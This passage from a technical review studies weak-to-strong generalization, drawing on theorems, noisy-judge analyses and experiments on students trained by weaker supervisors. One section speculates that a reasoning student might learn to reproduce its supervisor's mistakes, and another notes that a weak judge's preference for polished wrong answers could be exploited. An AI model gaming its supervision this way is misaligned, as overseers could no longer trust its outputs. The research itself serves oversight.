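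where the signal is how strongly the true pattern contributes to the student's prediction and the noise is the contribution of everything else. Accuracy is about 53% when the ratio is 0.1, 75% when it is 1, and 97% when it is 10.

With enough weak labels, the ratio grows with the size of the problem and accuracy approaches 100%, but with too few, the ratio shrinks towards zero and the student ends up guessing too. The proof also puts an upper limit on the number of labels, and Wu and Sahai expect a student with far more labels than features to imitate its supervisor. A model can't improve by labelling data for a copy of itself, because the gain depends on the student having better features.

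Unlike the student confined to the horizontal axis, this student could represent its supervisor exactly. Its predictions match the supervisor's on every training example and differ only on new examples, where the training labels don't determine what it predicts. A student can therefore improve on its supervisor even when it is able to copy the supervisor's mistakes.

However, "almost random" labels are more informative on yes-or-no questions than they would be on open-ended ones. On a yes-or-no question, a supervisor that is right 51% of the time slightly favours the correct answer. On a mathematics problem whose answer could be any number, a supervisor that is right close to 0% of the time may give one particular wrong answer more often than the correct one, and extra labels would then strengthen the wrong answer. Wu and Sahai suggest that their theory could be extended to next-token prediction,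 which is how language models write text, but they don't analyse it.

### How far the student can get from its supervisor

Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, derived a limit on how much a student's error can differ from its supervisor's:

$$\left|\,\text{student error} - \text{supervisor error}\,\right| \le C\sqrt{\text{disagreement}}$$

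Here *C* is a positive constant, and error and disagreement are both KL divergences, which measure how far one set of probabilities is from another. A student that closely matches its supervisor's probabilities can't be much better or much worse than the supervisor. Ordinary training on weak labels reduces disagreement, so too much of it removes the student's room to improve on the supervisor. This fits Burns and colleagues' finding that students often did better when training stopped early.

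Yao and colleagues proved a similar limit for calibration. A model is well calibrated if, for example, about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct. On a scale from 0 to 2, the calibration errors of the student and supervisor can differ by at most

$$2\sqrt{1 - e^{-\text{disagreement}}}$$

A disagreement of 0.01 keeps the calibration errors of the student and supervisor within about 0.2 of each other, while a disagreement of 1 allows a gap of about 1.6, which is almost no restriction. So a student that closely imitates a badly calibrated supervisor will also be badly calibrated. This is a problem for methods that let a confident student overrule its supervisor, because the student may have copied its confidence from the supervisor.

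### Applying these results to a chain of thought

One could apply the theorems about classification to chains of thought by treating each possible sequence of tokens as a separate label. The result would be hard to interpret, because there are many correct ways to write a solution, and a student and supervisor can disagree about the text when neither has made a mistake. Their disagreement is therefore a poor guide to how many errors the student has corrected.

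Convexity is also hard to satisfy. Mixing two chain-of-thought models would mean picking one at random for each problem and having it write the whole chain. A single network generally can't reproduce that mixture exactly. Mulgund and Pabbaraju's result allows for mixtures of several models, but developers usually train only one model.

The explanation based on neighbours has a different problem. Changing one word in a film review rarely changes its sentiment, but changing one number in a mathematics problem usually changes the answer. Paraphrasing the problem keeps the answer the same, but a supervisor that can't solve the original will probably fail on the paraphrases too. Similar problems do share a method, however. A supervisor might carry out a certain kind of step correctly in most chains and make mistakes in a few, and the student could learn the step without the mistakes. This seems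 plausible, and it would help explain a result in *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025), where students on two mathematics datasets did worse than their supervisors when they trained on answers without reasoning. But an argument based on individual steps also has to account for errors building up. If a model gets each step right 99% of the time, independently, it completes a 100-step chain without a mistake only 37% of the time.

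### Theorems about multi-step reasoning

Very little theory combines weak supervision with multi-step reasoning. There seems to be no published theorem showing when a student trained on a weaker model's faulty chains of thought will become more accurate than that model.

Most theory of learning from chains of thought assumes that the chains are correct. *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* (2026) compares how many examples a student needs when it sees an expert's full reasoning and when it sees only the final answers. *Optimal Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Learning via Bagging* (2026) also studies students that see the full chain, and counts an output as wrong if any token is incorrect. Both papers study how quickly a student can learn from a reliable teacher, so neither explains how a student could outperform a weak teacher.

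Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, come closer, because their results don't require the source of the chains to be correct. They describe what happens when a student learns by next-token prediction, as it does in SFT. If the student can represent the source, it gets closer to it with more data, and longer chains don't make the guarantee worse. For any quality score between 0 and 1,

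$$\text{student's average score} \ge \text{source's average score} - D$$

where *D* is the distance between the chains that the two models tend to write. Rohatgi and colleagues use this inequality to guarantee that the student is nearly as good as its source. But it holds for any score, including one that gives 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a correct one. Applied to that score, it means that the student's accuracy can't exceed the source's by more than *D* either. More data reduces *D* towards zero. A strong student that can represent its weak supervisor, and that trains on enough of the supervisor's chains, will therefore end up just as accurate as the supervisor and no more.

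A student can also escape this limit if it has less data, stops training early, or answers differently from how it was trained. Wu and Sahai cite Zhang and colleagues (2024), who found that temperature, which controls how often a model chooses less likely tokens, can help a generative model surpass its sources. Suppose a supervisor gets a certain step right 60% of the time and makes various mistakes otherwise. A student that copies those probabilities will also be right 60% of the time, but if it always chooses the most likely option, it will always be right on that step. This only works where the supervisor's most common choice is correct, so it removes occasional mistakes but doesn't help with steps the supervisor almost always gets wrong.

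Rohatgi and colleagues proved that when a student can't represent its source, next-token training can leave it further from the source as chains get longer, even when a much closer fit exists. In the worst case, any training method that adds up a separate loss for each token has this weakness. In the theorem by Charikar and colleagues, a student benefits from being unable to represent its supervisor's errors, but in a long chain the same inability could make it drift away from the supervisor. The theory measures only the distance from the source, so it doesn't establish whether the drift would be towards the truth or away from it.

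In reinforcement learning, the student writes the chains of thought and the supervisor only judges them. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) analyses this kind of training with an unreliable judge. The outcome depends on *J*, the share of correct attempts the judge accepts minus the share of wrong attempts it accepts. If *J* is positive, wrong answers disappear and the judge's errors mostly just slow the process down. If *J* is zero, training has no consistent effect, and if it is negative, wrong answers replace correct ones. In this model, wrong answers would disappear even with a judge that accepted 60% of correct attempts and 50% of wrong ones.

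This result is encouraging for weak supervision, but *Checking the Checkers* (2026) explains that the formula rests on a strong assumption, that the judge's errors depend only on whether an attempt is correct. A weak judge's errors may also depend on other things, such as style. Suppose it accepts 70% of correct attempts, 30% of clumsy wrong ones and 95% of polished wrong ones. If one wrong attempt in ten is polished, the judge accepts 36.5% of wrong attempts overall, so *J* is well above zero. Yet polished wrong answers earn more reward than correct ones, and training will tend to make them more common. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) derive corrections for random errors in the rewards. These corrections depend on estimates of how often the judge is wrong, and errors that vary with style would not fit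 their model of the noise.

In *Verify to Amplify*, Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2026) prove the theorem closest to weak supervision of individual steps. They start with a weak generator, a model that has only a small chance of writing a correct next step, and train a verifier to check each step as the generator writes it. When the verifier rejects a step, the generator tries again. A generator that gets each step right 10% of the time has about a one in 10<sup>20</sup> chance of completing a 20-step chain unaided. With a perfect verifier and up to 50 attempts at each step, it succeeds about 90% of the time. The method can also combine several generators to solve problems that none could solve alone.

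Balcan and colleagues allow the verifier to make mistakes, but they limit the two kinds separately because their effects differ. If the verifier rejects a correct step, the generator can usually try again, but if it accepts a wrong one, later steps build on the error. However, the verifier has to learn from an expert who can find the first wrong step in a chain, or from a small set of correct solutions to each problem that includes all the acceptable ones. The weak model in this theorem is the one being supervised. A weak supervisor couldn't provide either kind of training data for problems beyond its abilities.

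*Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) studies trained verifiers that make mistakes, which long chains tend to amplify. In its mathematical model, occasionally erasing some of the text and trying again provably limits this amplification. The guarantee applies to writing chains with a verifier's help, not to what a student would learn from training on the verifier's judgements.

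## Why single-pass label tests may not show what reasoning models do

Most of the experiments and theory so far concern students that give a label in a single forward pass. A network that reasons first can solve problems that it can't solve in one pass, but it also has more chances to make mistakes and is usually trained differently. Any of these differences could make it easier or harder to surpass a weak supervisor, so neither the good label results (on the language datasets) nor the poor ones (in reward modelling) necessarily apply to reasoning models.

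### A single pass has a fixed number of steps

Almost all large language models are transformers, which pass text through a fixed stack of layers. Each layer can use only what the layers below it computed, so a network with 80 layers can carry out at most 80 stages of computation in sequence, however hard the question is. When a model writes a chain of thought, it runs the whole network again for every token and can use what it has already written. A chain of 1,000 tokens allows up to 80,000 stages in sequence.

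Suppose a question describes five cups in a row, gives a long list of rearrangements and asks for the final order. A model that writes a chain can note the order after each rearrangement, which makes every step easy. A model that answers in a single pass has to combine the whole list within its layers. Some long questions don't have this difficulty. For example, a model can tell whether a list contains an odd number of 1s by counting them all at once, because their order doesn't matter.

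Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, trained transformers on both kinds of task. A single layer was enough to answer the odd-or-even question without a chain of thought. Three other tasks seem to need many steps in sequence: combining rearrangements, squaring a number repeatedly and working out the output of a logic circuit. On these, transformers that answered at once needed a great many layers or failed altogether, while those that wrote out intermediate steps succeeded with only a few layers.

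Theorists describe the difference using circuit complexity, which classifies problems by the kind of logic circuit that can solve them. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) survey the results in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*. Under realistic assumptions about numerical precision, a transformer without a chain can solve only problems in the class TC⁰. Circuits with a fixed number of layers can solve these problems, however long the input, using a number of gates that grows no faster than some power of the input length. The gates are AND, OR, NOT and majority, which outputs 1 if most of its inputs are 1. With a chain, the class of problems a transformer can solve depends on how long the chain can be.

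| Length of chain for an input of *n* tokens | Problems a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| No chain | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log *n* steps | Still only problems in TC⁰ |
| About *n* steps | Any problem that a machine with a fixed number of internal states can solve, and some harder ones, but none that need much more than *n*² time |
| Up to any fixed power of *n* | Exactly the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time |

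For an input of 1,000 tokens, log *n* is about ten steps. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, could not identify any reasoning problem that such a short chain would help with. A chain about as long as the input is enough to keep track of the cups. Li and colleagues proved a similar result, that a transformer with *T* steps of reasoning can compute anything a circuit with *T* gates can.

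Nobody has proved that TC⁰ is smaller than the class of problems solvable in polynomial time, although most theorists believe it is. The proofs also concern the worst case as inputs grow without limit. Some assume an idealised form of attention, the mechanism by which a transformer combines information from different tokens. The proofs show that suitable weights exist, but not that training would find them.

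*The Kinetics of Reasoning* (2025) provides some evidence by comparing transformers trained on chains of thought with transformers trained to answer synthetic problems directly. The chains generally improved results on problems unlike those in training. The model with chains reached 92% on such problems in one sorting task, and it was the only one to generalise at all in another task. Both kinds of model still failed on some tasks.

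A single-pass test can miss much of what a student can do. If a problem needs more sequential steps than the network's layers allow, the student will fail even after training on correct labels. The strong ceiling will then be low, and PGR will measure only how well the supervisor elicited the ability that fits into one pass.

This matters less if the test questions are short. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) proves that a transformer can solve problems like the cup problem in a single pass if its number of layers grows with the logarithm of the input length. The model can combine neighbouring rearrangements in pairs, then keep combining the results in pairs, so 1,000 rearrangements take about ten rounds and a million take about 20. Logarithmic depth is also enough to check whether two points in a network are connected, which is a basic part of multi-step reasoning. A large model could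 therefore handle fairly long problems of these kinds without a chain of thought. However, theorists doubt that every problem can be split up this way, and working out the output of a logic circuit probably can't.

Chains may also change what the student needs to learn from its supervisor. In *On the Cost and Benefit of Chain of Thought*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026) give the example of a model that has only practised multiplying single digits, multiplying by 10 and adding, but can still work out 7 × 26 by finding 7 × 2 = 14, 14 × 10 = 140, 7 × 6 = 42 and 140 + 42 = 182. If a weak supervisor is reliable on the small steps but fails on the whole problem, a student trained on its labels for those steps might solve the whole problem by combining them. A test where the student gives one label per problem would never detect this. But the supervisor can write chains too, so the example doesn't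 explain why the student would combine the steps more successfully than the supervisor.

The circuit results show that, with long enough chains, large and small transformers can in principle solve the same class of problems, so they don't explain the difference between strong and weak models either. In practice, much of that difference is probably in how often each model makes a mistake along the way.

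### Lucky guesses and long solutions

Suppose a problem takes 20 steps and a model gets each step right 95% of the time, independently of the others. It gets all 20 steps right only 36% of the time. If the question has a yes-or-no answer, and the model answers correctly half the time after making a mistake, it will still answer 68% of such questions correctly.

| Reliability of each step | Whole solution correct | Yes-or-no answer correct |
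|---|---|---|
| 90% | 12% | 56% |
| 95% | 36% | 68% |
| 98% | 67% | 83% |
| 99% | 82% | 91% |

A yes-or-no score is therefore weak evidence of how often the model reasoned soundly. A model that scores 56% may be solving one problem in eight and guessing on the rest, or it may be responding to some feature of the questions that correlates with the right answer.

Guessing does not in itself distort PGR, though. In this example, yes-or-no accuracy is halfway between 100% and the share of problems the model solves properly. If the supervisor's steps are 95% reliable, the student's 98% and the ceiling model's 99%, the PGR is about 67% on both the full-solution test and the yes-or-no test. But differences in accuracy are half as large on the yes-or-no test, so researchers would need about four times as many questions to measure them equally well.

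The more serious problem is that yes-or-no questions make it easier for a student to correct its supervisor's errors. If the student disagrees with a wrong label on a yes-or-no question, it is automatically right, but on an open-ended problem it still has to find the correct answer. Results on yes-or-no questions could therefore overestimate how well students would overcome their supervisors' errors in long solutions.

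Careful design can avoid some of this. For example, researchers could ask a yes-or-no question about each of the 20 steps. A model that guessed would get all 20 right only about once in a million attempts. But the student would be judging steps that somebody else had written, so the test would still not show whether it could produce the solution itself.

The 36% figure also depends on an assumption that often fails, which is that one mistake ruins the solution. If the model noticed and corrected half of its mistakes, its success rate would be about 60%. Zhang and colleagues analysed how errors travel along a chain by dividing the total error into two parts:

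$$\text{total error} \le \text{error on the last step after a correct chain} + \text{error from following a wrong chain}$$

The first part can be small even for a hard problem, because a correct chain leaves only an easy last step. The second part depends on how each step passes on earlier errors. If the model in the multiplication example wrote 7 × 2 = 15, the next step would turn this into 150 and the final answer would be 192, which is 10 too high. If it wrote 7 × 6 = 43 instead, the final answer would be 183, only 1 too high.

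Zhang and colleagues proved that the total error can stay bounded, grow in proportion to the number of steps, or grow exponentially. The outcome depends on how strongly small changes in one answer affect later questions and answers. If nothing limits those effects, the error from a wrong chain can be arbitrarily large, even when each of the model's answers is close to correct. A weak supervisor that slightly improves a student's accuracy on single steps might therefore greatly improve its long solutions, or hardly change them.

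### The ceiling depends on how much the model may write

In a single-pass test, every model runs once per question. A reasoning model's accuracy depends on how many tokens it may write, so the three accuracies in the PGR formula do too. In this invented example, the same three models answer with two different limits:

| | Up to 1,000 tokens | Up to 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | 40% | 50% |
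| Student after weak training | 55% | 60% |
| Strong ceiling | 60% | 80% |
| PGR | 75% | 33% |

Every model does better with the higher limit, but the PGR falls by more than half because the ceiling rises most. A researcher who gave the student 10,000 tokens and held the other two models to 1,000 would report a PGR of 100%. A PGR for reasoning models therefore means little without each model's token limit. The limit also matters when the supervisor labels the training data, since the supervisor will probably make fewer mistakes if it can reason for longer.

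More reasoning does not always help. Takanami and Pehlevan (2026), in *An Asymptotic Theory of Chain-of-Thought in In-Context Learning*, analysed a simple model that estimates a list of unknown numbers from a set of examples. In training, the model learns one way of improving its estimate, and when tested it applies that improvement again and again. After many steps *t*, its error follows the formula

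$$\text{error after } t \text{ steps} - \text{limit} \approx \frac{K\,\Lambda^t}{\sqrt{t}}$$

where *K* is a constant and the limit is the error that remains however long the model continues. If Λ is less than 1, the error falls exponentially towards the limit. If Λ is exactly 1, it falls much more slowly, and if Λ is greater than 1, each step eventually makes the estimate worse. Takanami and Pehlevan call this last case overthinking. It happens when the model has trained on too few different tasks, so the improvement it learned is unreliable. When Λ is below 1 but the examples contain too little information to determine all the unknown numbers, the error stops falling before it reaches zero.

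They found the same pattern in experiments with the kind of attention that language models use, although the task was still estimating numbers. If language models behave similarly, the student and the ceiling model could do best at different token limits. A student trained on a weak supervisor's short or faulty reasoning might stop improving at 2,000 tokens, while the copy trained on correct answers keeps improving up to 20,000. A test at 2,000 tokens would make the weak supervision look better than it was.

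Researchers can deal with this by giving every model the same limit and reporting PGR at several limits. This makes reasoning experiments more expensive than label tests and their results harder to summarise, but it isn't a reason to avoid them.

### Deliberating about the supervisor

A student that reasons before it answers can reason about where its training labels come from. Suppose a supervisor labels long multiplications and often forgets to carry a digit. The student might work out that the supervisor wanted correct products and treat the wrong answers as slips, or it might work out that the supervisor forgets to carry and reproduce the mistake.

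Training on the labels rewards a student for predicting the supervisor's mistakes as well as its correct answers. If 80% of the supervisor's answers are correct, 15% contain the carrying mistake and 5% contain random errors, a student that always multiplies correctly will match 80% of the labels, and one that also predicts the carrying mistakes will match 95%. A single-pass student has the same incentive, but it can only learn patterns that its layers can compute in one pass. A reasoning student could do the multiplication, check whether it involves carrying, and then write the answer the supervisor would have given. Burns and colleagues found that students almost stopped improving on their supervisor when its answers were easy to reproduce, and reasoning might make them easier to reproduce.

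On the other hand, the student already knows how to multiply but would have to discover the supervisor's habit. Early training might bring out correct multiplication first, and the researchers might stop before the student learned to imitate the mistakes. A student that deliberates about its supervisor may also write down that it is doing so. If the written reasoning is faithful, the researchers would then have a warning that a single-pass label can't provide.

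Both possibilities are speculative, and a label test can't show which is more likely because it gives the student no room to deliberate. In the original experiments on language tasks, more capable students copied fewer of their supervisor's mistakes, but this may not remain true once a student can use thousands of tokens to work out what its supervisor would say.

### Wrong labels the student would never produce

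A classifier trained on a wrong label always learns something from it, because the label contributes to the loss whatever the classifier would have answered. Reasoning models often learn from their own attempts instead. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (2026) explains that in reinforcement learning with an answer key, training reinforces a wrong answer in the key only if the model produces that answer.

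Suppose the correct answer to a problem is 84, the supervisor's answer key has 917, and the student makes 16 attempts. If none of them ends in 917, every attempt earns the same reward of zero. Training compares the attempts with each other, so equal rewards favour none of them and the wrong label does no harm. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* calls this an inactive noisy label. Now suppose the key has 48, the result of a common slip that also appears in three of the 16 attempts. This is an active noisy label, because those three attempts earn a reward and become more likely, while the attempts that reached 84 become less likely.

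On a yes-or-no question, a student that is at all unsure will sometimes give either answer, so nearly every wrong label is active. In this way, label tests are harder than open-ended problems, where a supervisor's mistakes may be too strange for the student to repeat. But an inactive label teaches the student nothing, so if a supervisor gives strange wrong answers to every problem it can't solve, the student will avoid the supervisor's mistakes on those problems without learning to solve them.

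Wrong labels are more worrying when they match mistakes the student already tends to make. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* replaces some correct answers with the model's most frequent wrong answer, so each corrupted label is active wherever the model still gives that answer. The effect varied by model, and a Llama model learned the corrupted answers to mathematics problems almost as fast as the correct ones. A weak supervisor from the same family as its student may well make similar mistakes, in which case many of its wrong labels would be active.

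Label tests are still relevant to this kind of training when a reward model supplies the rewards, but they can't show how the student will respond to the reward model's mistakes.

### A direct comparison with and without chains

The appendix of *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* compares students trained on a weak model's written reasoning with students trained on answers alone. The test was GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems.

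| | With chains | Answers alone |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | 74.8% | 14.6% |
| Student after weak training | 75.2% | 13.64% |
| Strong ceiling | 80.36% | 30.93% |
| PGR | 7.2% | −5.9% |

The student scored above its supervisor with chains and below it without them, as one would expect if chains matter, but neither result is good evidence that the two differed at all. GSM8K has 1,319 test problems, so the standard error of a score near 75% is about 1.2 points, or 16 problems. The student solved about five more problems than its supervisor with chains and about 13 fewer without them.

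The ceilings are more informative. Even with correct answers to learn from, the student solved only 31% of the problems when it had to answer at once, compared with 80% when it could reason. The answers-only test therefore missed about 49 points of the student's ability, a gap far too large to be due to chance. This fits the theoretical results about sequential steps and suggests that a PGR measured without chains describes only a small part of what the student can do.

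The comparison also includes MATH, a harder set of problems. With chains, the supervisor scored 23.8%, the student 27.2% and the ceiling model 33.2%, for a PGR of 36%. The figures without chains appear to contain a copying mistake. The supervisor's 14.6% and the ceiling's 30.93% are the same as on GSM8K, and 30.93% is not a possible score on this test, because it has 500 problems and scores move in steps of 0.2 points. With the student's score of 11.4%, these figures give a PGR of −19.6%, but the printed value is −31.8%. That column is too unreliable to draw conclusions from.

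For both datasets, the table's caption attributes the results to DeepSeek models, but the figures with chains match those that the paper reports elsewhere for Llama 3, with the 8B model supervising the 70B model. DeepSeek's actual results with chains are much better. On GSM8K, the supervisor scored 48.36%, the student 62.39% and the ceiling model 75.66%, a PGR of 51%. The student's 14-point gain over the supervisor is far too large to be chance. If the answers-only figures do come from DeepSeek, chains made much more difference than the table suggests, but if they come from Llama 3, the comparison remains inconclusive.

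Even a corrected table would leave some doubt about the cause. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* suggests that chains let the student check each of the supervisor's steps and learn how to break a problem down, whereas a wrong answer alone teaches it only something false. This is plausible, but the labels may also have differed in quality. The appendix describes the direct answers only as "manually constructed". If the supervisor produced them without reasoning, about 85% of them may have been wrong, and no student could be expected to learn much from them. If the researchers took them from the ends of the supervisor's chains, most would have been right, and the missing reasoning would be a more likely explanation. The comparison also omits the student's accuracy before weak training, so it can't show how much the supervisor contributed in either condition.

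A cleaner test would separate what the student sees in training from what it may write when tested, which change together in the table. One student could train on the supervisor's full chains and another on the same final answers with the reasoning removed. Each should then answer the test questions twice, once immediately and once after reasoning.

The same paper reports a more positive result for training on labels alone. It used SciQ, a set of science questions, as a classification task with a supervisor that was 83.8% accurate. Ordinary training on the supervisor's labels raised Qwen-7B to 87.3%, against a ceiling of 90.0% (a PGR of 56%), and Qwen-14B to 88.6%, against a ceiling of 93.5% (a PGR of 49%). Students can evidently improve on their supervisors without chains of thought when the task mostly requires knowledge that they can retrieve in a single pass. The failure on GSM8K, if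 it was one, probably has more to do with multi-step arithmetic than with training on labels.

### What label tests are good for

Label tests take little compute because each answer needs one pass instead of thousands, so researchers can repeat them with many pairs of models. Their results also depend on fewer design choices. In the GSM8K experiments with chains, the Llama supervisor did worse than expected, so the researchers added a worked example to its prompt. They also discarded responses that had no valid answer or didn't follow the required format. These choices are reasonable, but their effect on the supervisor's accuracy or the training data can be larger than the small gains the experiment is meant to measure.

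Label tests also let researchers control the quality of supervision precisely and easily while keeping everything else the same. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports a reward model, based on Llama 3.1 8B, that scored 0.843 on a standard benchmark after training on clean preference labels. It still scored 0.757 when half the labels were random, and 0.532, which is close to chance, when all of them were. The random labels harmed its judgements about reasoning and difficult conversations more than its other judgements. Because these errors had no pattern, the experiment doesn't show how a weak supervisor's systematic mistakes would affect the model.

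Some of the systems that developers most need to supervise also give labels, including reward models and the safety classifiers that decide whether to block a message. Many do this in a single pass, since a classifier that screens every message has to be fast. For these systems, a label test directly measures the ability that matters.

A model can still reason at length before giving a single label, which keeps the scoring simple and removes the limit on sequential steps. *RM-R1* (2025) describes a reward model that reads a prompt and two replies, writes out a judgement and then picks the better reply. The researchers first trained it to reproduce high-quality reasoning and then used reinforcement learning, because a model trained only by imitation tended to overfit to patterns in its training examples. They treated the preference labels as correct throughout, so RM-R1 shows how to train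 a judge that reasons but doesn't test what happens when its supervisor is weak.

*GRAM-R²* (2025) comes closer, because its reward model learns partly from labels that may be wrong. The model first trains on labelled preferences and written reasons for them. It then predicts preferences for a batch of unlabelled examples, a second model writes reasons for those predictions, and the reward model trains again on the enlarged set. This repeats with further batches. The method filters out unreliable labels and poor explanations, since the reward model could otherwise train on its own mistakes along with reasons supporting them.

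The questionable labels in *GRAM-R²* come from the model itself rather than from a weaker supervisor, so the errors in them are probably ones the model already tends to make. Labels from a weaker supervisor could be worse for training because they are less accurate, or better because the student can detect their mistakes. To find out, researchers could train a reasoning judge on a small model's preferences and compare it with a copy trained on the same preferences that answers without reasoning first. Wen and colleagues' unsuccessful test on Claude Sonnet 4 would be a good setting for this comparison.

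## Fine-tuning on a weaker model's written reasoning

When a weak supervisor writes a full solution to each training question, its student can learn to reproduce the whole text, including the mistakes.

Most research on this design is therefore about filtering, which means choosing which solutions the student trains on. The most accurate filter checks final answers against an answer key, but someone with a key to the training questions has little need for a weak supervisor's answers. Without a key, researchers can select answers that two models agree on, answers that the supervisor gives consistently, or answers for which the supervisor's activations suggest that it was right.

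### Solutions on which two models agree

*Weak-to-Strong Reasoning* used Llama 2 70B as the student and three smaller models as supervisors. The researchers split the training questions of GSM8K and MATH in half. They fine-tuned each small model on correct solutions to the first half and had it write solutions to the second. The student received the questions in the second half (7,000 for GSM8K and 6,000 for MATH) without their correct answers.

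Training on all of the supervisor's solutions worked badly. With Gemma 2B as supervisor, the student reached only 29.0% on GSM8K, compared with Gemma's 25.2%. On MATH, it scored 10.0% to Gemma's 11.6%, a difference of eight problems that could easily be due to chance.

To filter the solutions, the researchers put four of the supervisor's solutions in the student's prompt as examples and had the student solve the training questions. They kept a question only if both models reached the same final answer. An open-ended problem has many possible wrong answers, so two models that agree are more likely to be right. The student then trained on both models' solutions to these questions. On GSM8K, the researchers repeated the process once, using solutions from the newly trained students.

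The next stage was preference training, which teaches a model to favour one response over another. The student answered each question several times, and the researchers treated an answer as correct if it came up often enough. They then paired the supervisor's solution with a student solution that reached a different answer, and trained the student to prefer whichever gave the common answer. In one training question, Bob has 10 roommates and John has five more than twice as many. The supervisor overlooked "twice" and answered 15, so the student learned to prefer its own solution, which gave 25.

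The GSM8K results, using the better of two preference methods, were:

| Supervisor | Supervisor's accuracy | Student after filtered fine-tuning | Student after preference training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 25.2% | 56.0% | 64.5% |
| Llama 2 7B | 33.8% | 62.6% | 68.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 59.5% | 68.4% | 72.2% |

Gemma's student scored 27 points higher than the version trained on every solution. But the student had already scored 56.5% before any fine-tuning, with only four of Gemma's solutions in its prompt. The filtered fine-tuning in the table didn't improve on that, although the best variant, which used a different mix of solutions, reached 60.1%. With four better-chosen examples, prompting alone reached 64.1%, about the same as the full procedure. The researchers point out that choosing good examples is difficult without knowing the correct answers, so a weak supervisor couldn't rely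 on this. But the result means Llama 2 70B could already solve most of these problems, and the training mainly got it to do so.

One comparison suggests that the supervisor's solutions helped the student. With Llama 2 7B as supervisor, preference training raised the student's accuracy from 62.6% to 66.2% when each pair included one of the supervisor's solutions, but left it almost unchanged, at 62.4%, when both solutions came from the student. The supervisor's solutions may have been useful mainly as examples of mistakes to avoid.

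On MATH, the students scored 14.0% to 14.8% after fine-tuning. One preference method raised their scores to 15% to 17%, and the other lowered them to 11.6% to 13.4%. The test has 500 problems, so most of these changes amount to about a dozen problems or fewer.

The researchers also had Llama 3 8B Instruct supervise Llama 3 70B on OlympicArena, a collection of olympiad-level problems in several subjects. The training questions came without solutions, which makes this test closer to the real case but leaves no ceiling to compare the student with. Of 313 test problems, the supervisor solved 37. The student solved 27 when prompted with four of the supervisor's solutions, 39 after training on all 6,020 of them, and 49 after filtering and preference training. The final student's lead of twelve problems over the supervisor is encouraging, but a difference of this size could be chance.

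### Filters that remove hard problems

*How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* filters solutions by the supervisor's consistency. The supervisor answers each question ten times, and the question stays in the training set if the most common answer appears often enough, for example seven times out of ten. The student trains on these solutions and then answers the discarded questions. Its consistent answers are added to the training set, and a fresh copy of the student trains on the combined set. Llama 3 8B Instruct supervised Llama 3 70B, and DeepSeek 7B Chat supervised DeepSeek 67B.

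| | Supervisor | Student, all solutions | Student, filtered solutions | Student, own answers added | Strong ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, GSM8K | 74.8% | 75.2% | 80.3% | 81.5% | 80.4% |
| Llama 3, MATH | 23.8% | 27.2% | 34.4% | 35.2% | 33.2% |
| DeepSeek, GSM8K | 48.4% | 62.4% | 71.1% | 72.9% | 75.7% |
| DeepSeek, MATH | 11.4% | 16.8% | 21.2% | 21.8% | 19.6% |

(Some of the published accuracies conflict with each other or are missing. The table uses the values that fit the published PGRs.)

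Filtering clearly helped. For Llama 3 on GSM8K, it added five points, or 67 problems, and raised PGR from 7% to 99%. The final PGR is above 100% in three of the four rows, but the students beat their ceilings by only 10 to 15 problems, which could be chance, and the researchers reported the best of several consistency thresholds. Finding the best threshold requires knowing the correct answers, although the choice made little difference on GSM8K. Students there scored between 79.0% and 80.3% after the first round with thresholds from 50% to 80%.

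The filter mostly removes problems the supervisor can't solve, because the supervisor is least consistent on them. This is a serious drawback when the goal is to generalise beyond the supervisor's abilities. As the researchers raised the filter's threshold, the average difficulty of the remaining MATH questions fell from 3.48 to 2.66 on a five-point scale, and the share of questions on counting and probability fell from 10.8% to 4.3%.

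Adding the student's own answers brings back some of the hard questions, but the supervisor does not label them directly. If a student improves on hard problems this way, it has learned from its own answers after initial training on the supervisor's. The extra round raised overall accuracy by 0.6 to 1.8 points. It helped only when the researchers filtered the student's answers too. Adding all of them to the GSM8K data left accuracy unchanged or lowered it by up to 1.2 points.

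Consistency also can't catch systematic errors. A supervisor that misunderstands a type of problem may give the same wrong answer ten times out of ten, and its solutions would then pass the filter at any threshold.

### Small supervisors already trained to reason

The models discussed so far wrote fairly short solutions. *Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision* used models closer to reasoning models. Its supervisors were small Qwen2.5 models trained with reinforcement learning on mathematics, and its students were larger Qwen2.5 models without that training. Each supervisor wrote one solution of up to 4,096 tokens to each of the harder MATH training questions, and the student trained on these solutions. The ceiling was the same student's performance after reinforcement learning.

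The researchers report recovering close to 94% of the gains from reinforcement learning. That figure comes from one student, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, on MATH. The student scored 60.2% before training, and its ceiling was 80.2%.

| Training solutions | Supervisor | Student after training | Reasoning Gap Recovered | Share of the gain from reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the 0.5B model, all | 32.2% | 52.0% | 41% | −41% |
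| From the 0.5B model, correct answers only | 32.2% | 69.2% | 77% | 45% |
| From the 1.5B model, all | 59.0% | 71.2% | 58% | 55% |
| From the 1.5B model, correct answers only | 59.0% | 79.0% | 94% | 94% |

The last column measures improvement from the untrained student's accuracy instead of from the supervisor's. In the top row, the student's accuracy fell by eight points, yet its Reasoning Gap Recovered is 41%.

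The 94% also depends on an answer key. The researchers discarded every solution with a wrong final answer, and without this filter the figure is 58%. With a key, they could have used reinforcement learning instead, so the practical benefit is shorter training (by a factor of 25 for this pairing). The supervisors had also been trained using correct answers, through reinforcement learning on MATH training problems that probably included many of the questions they later answered for the student.

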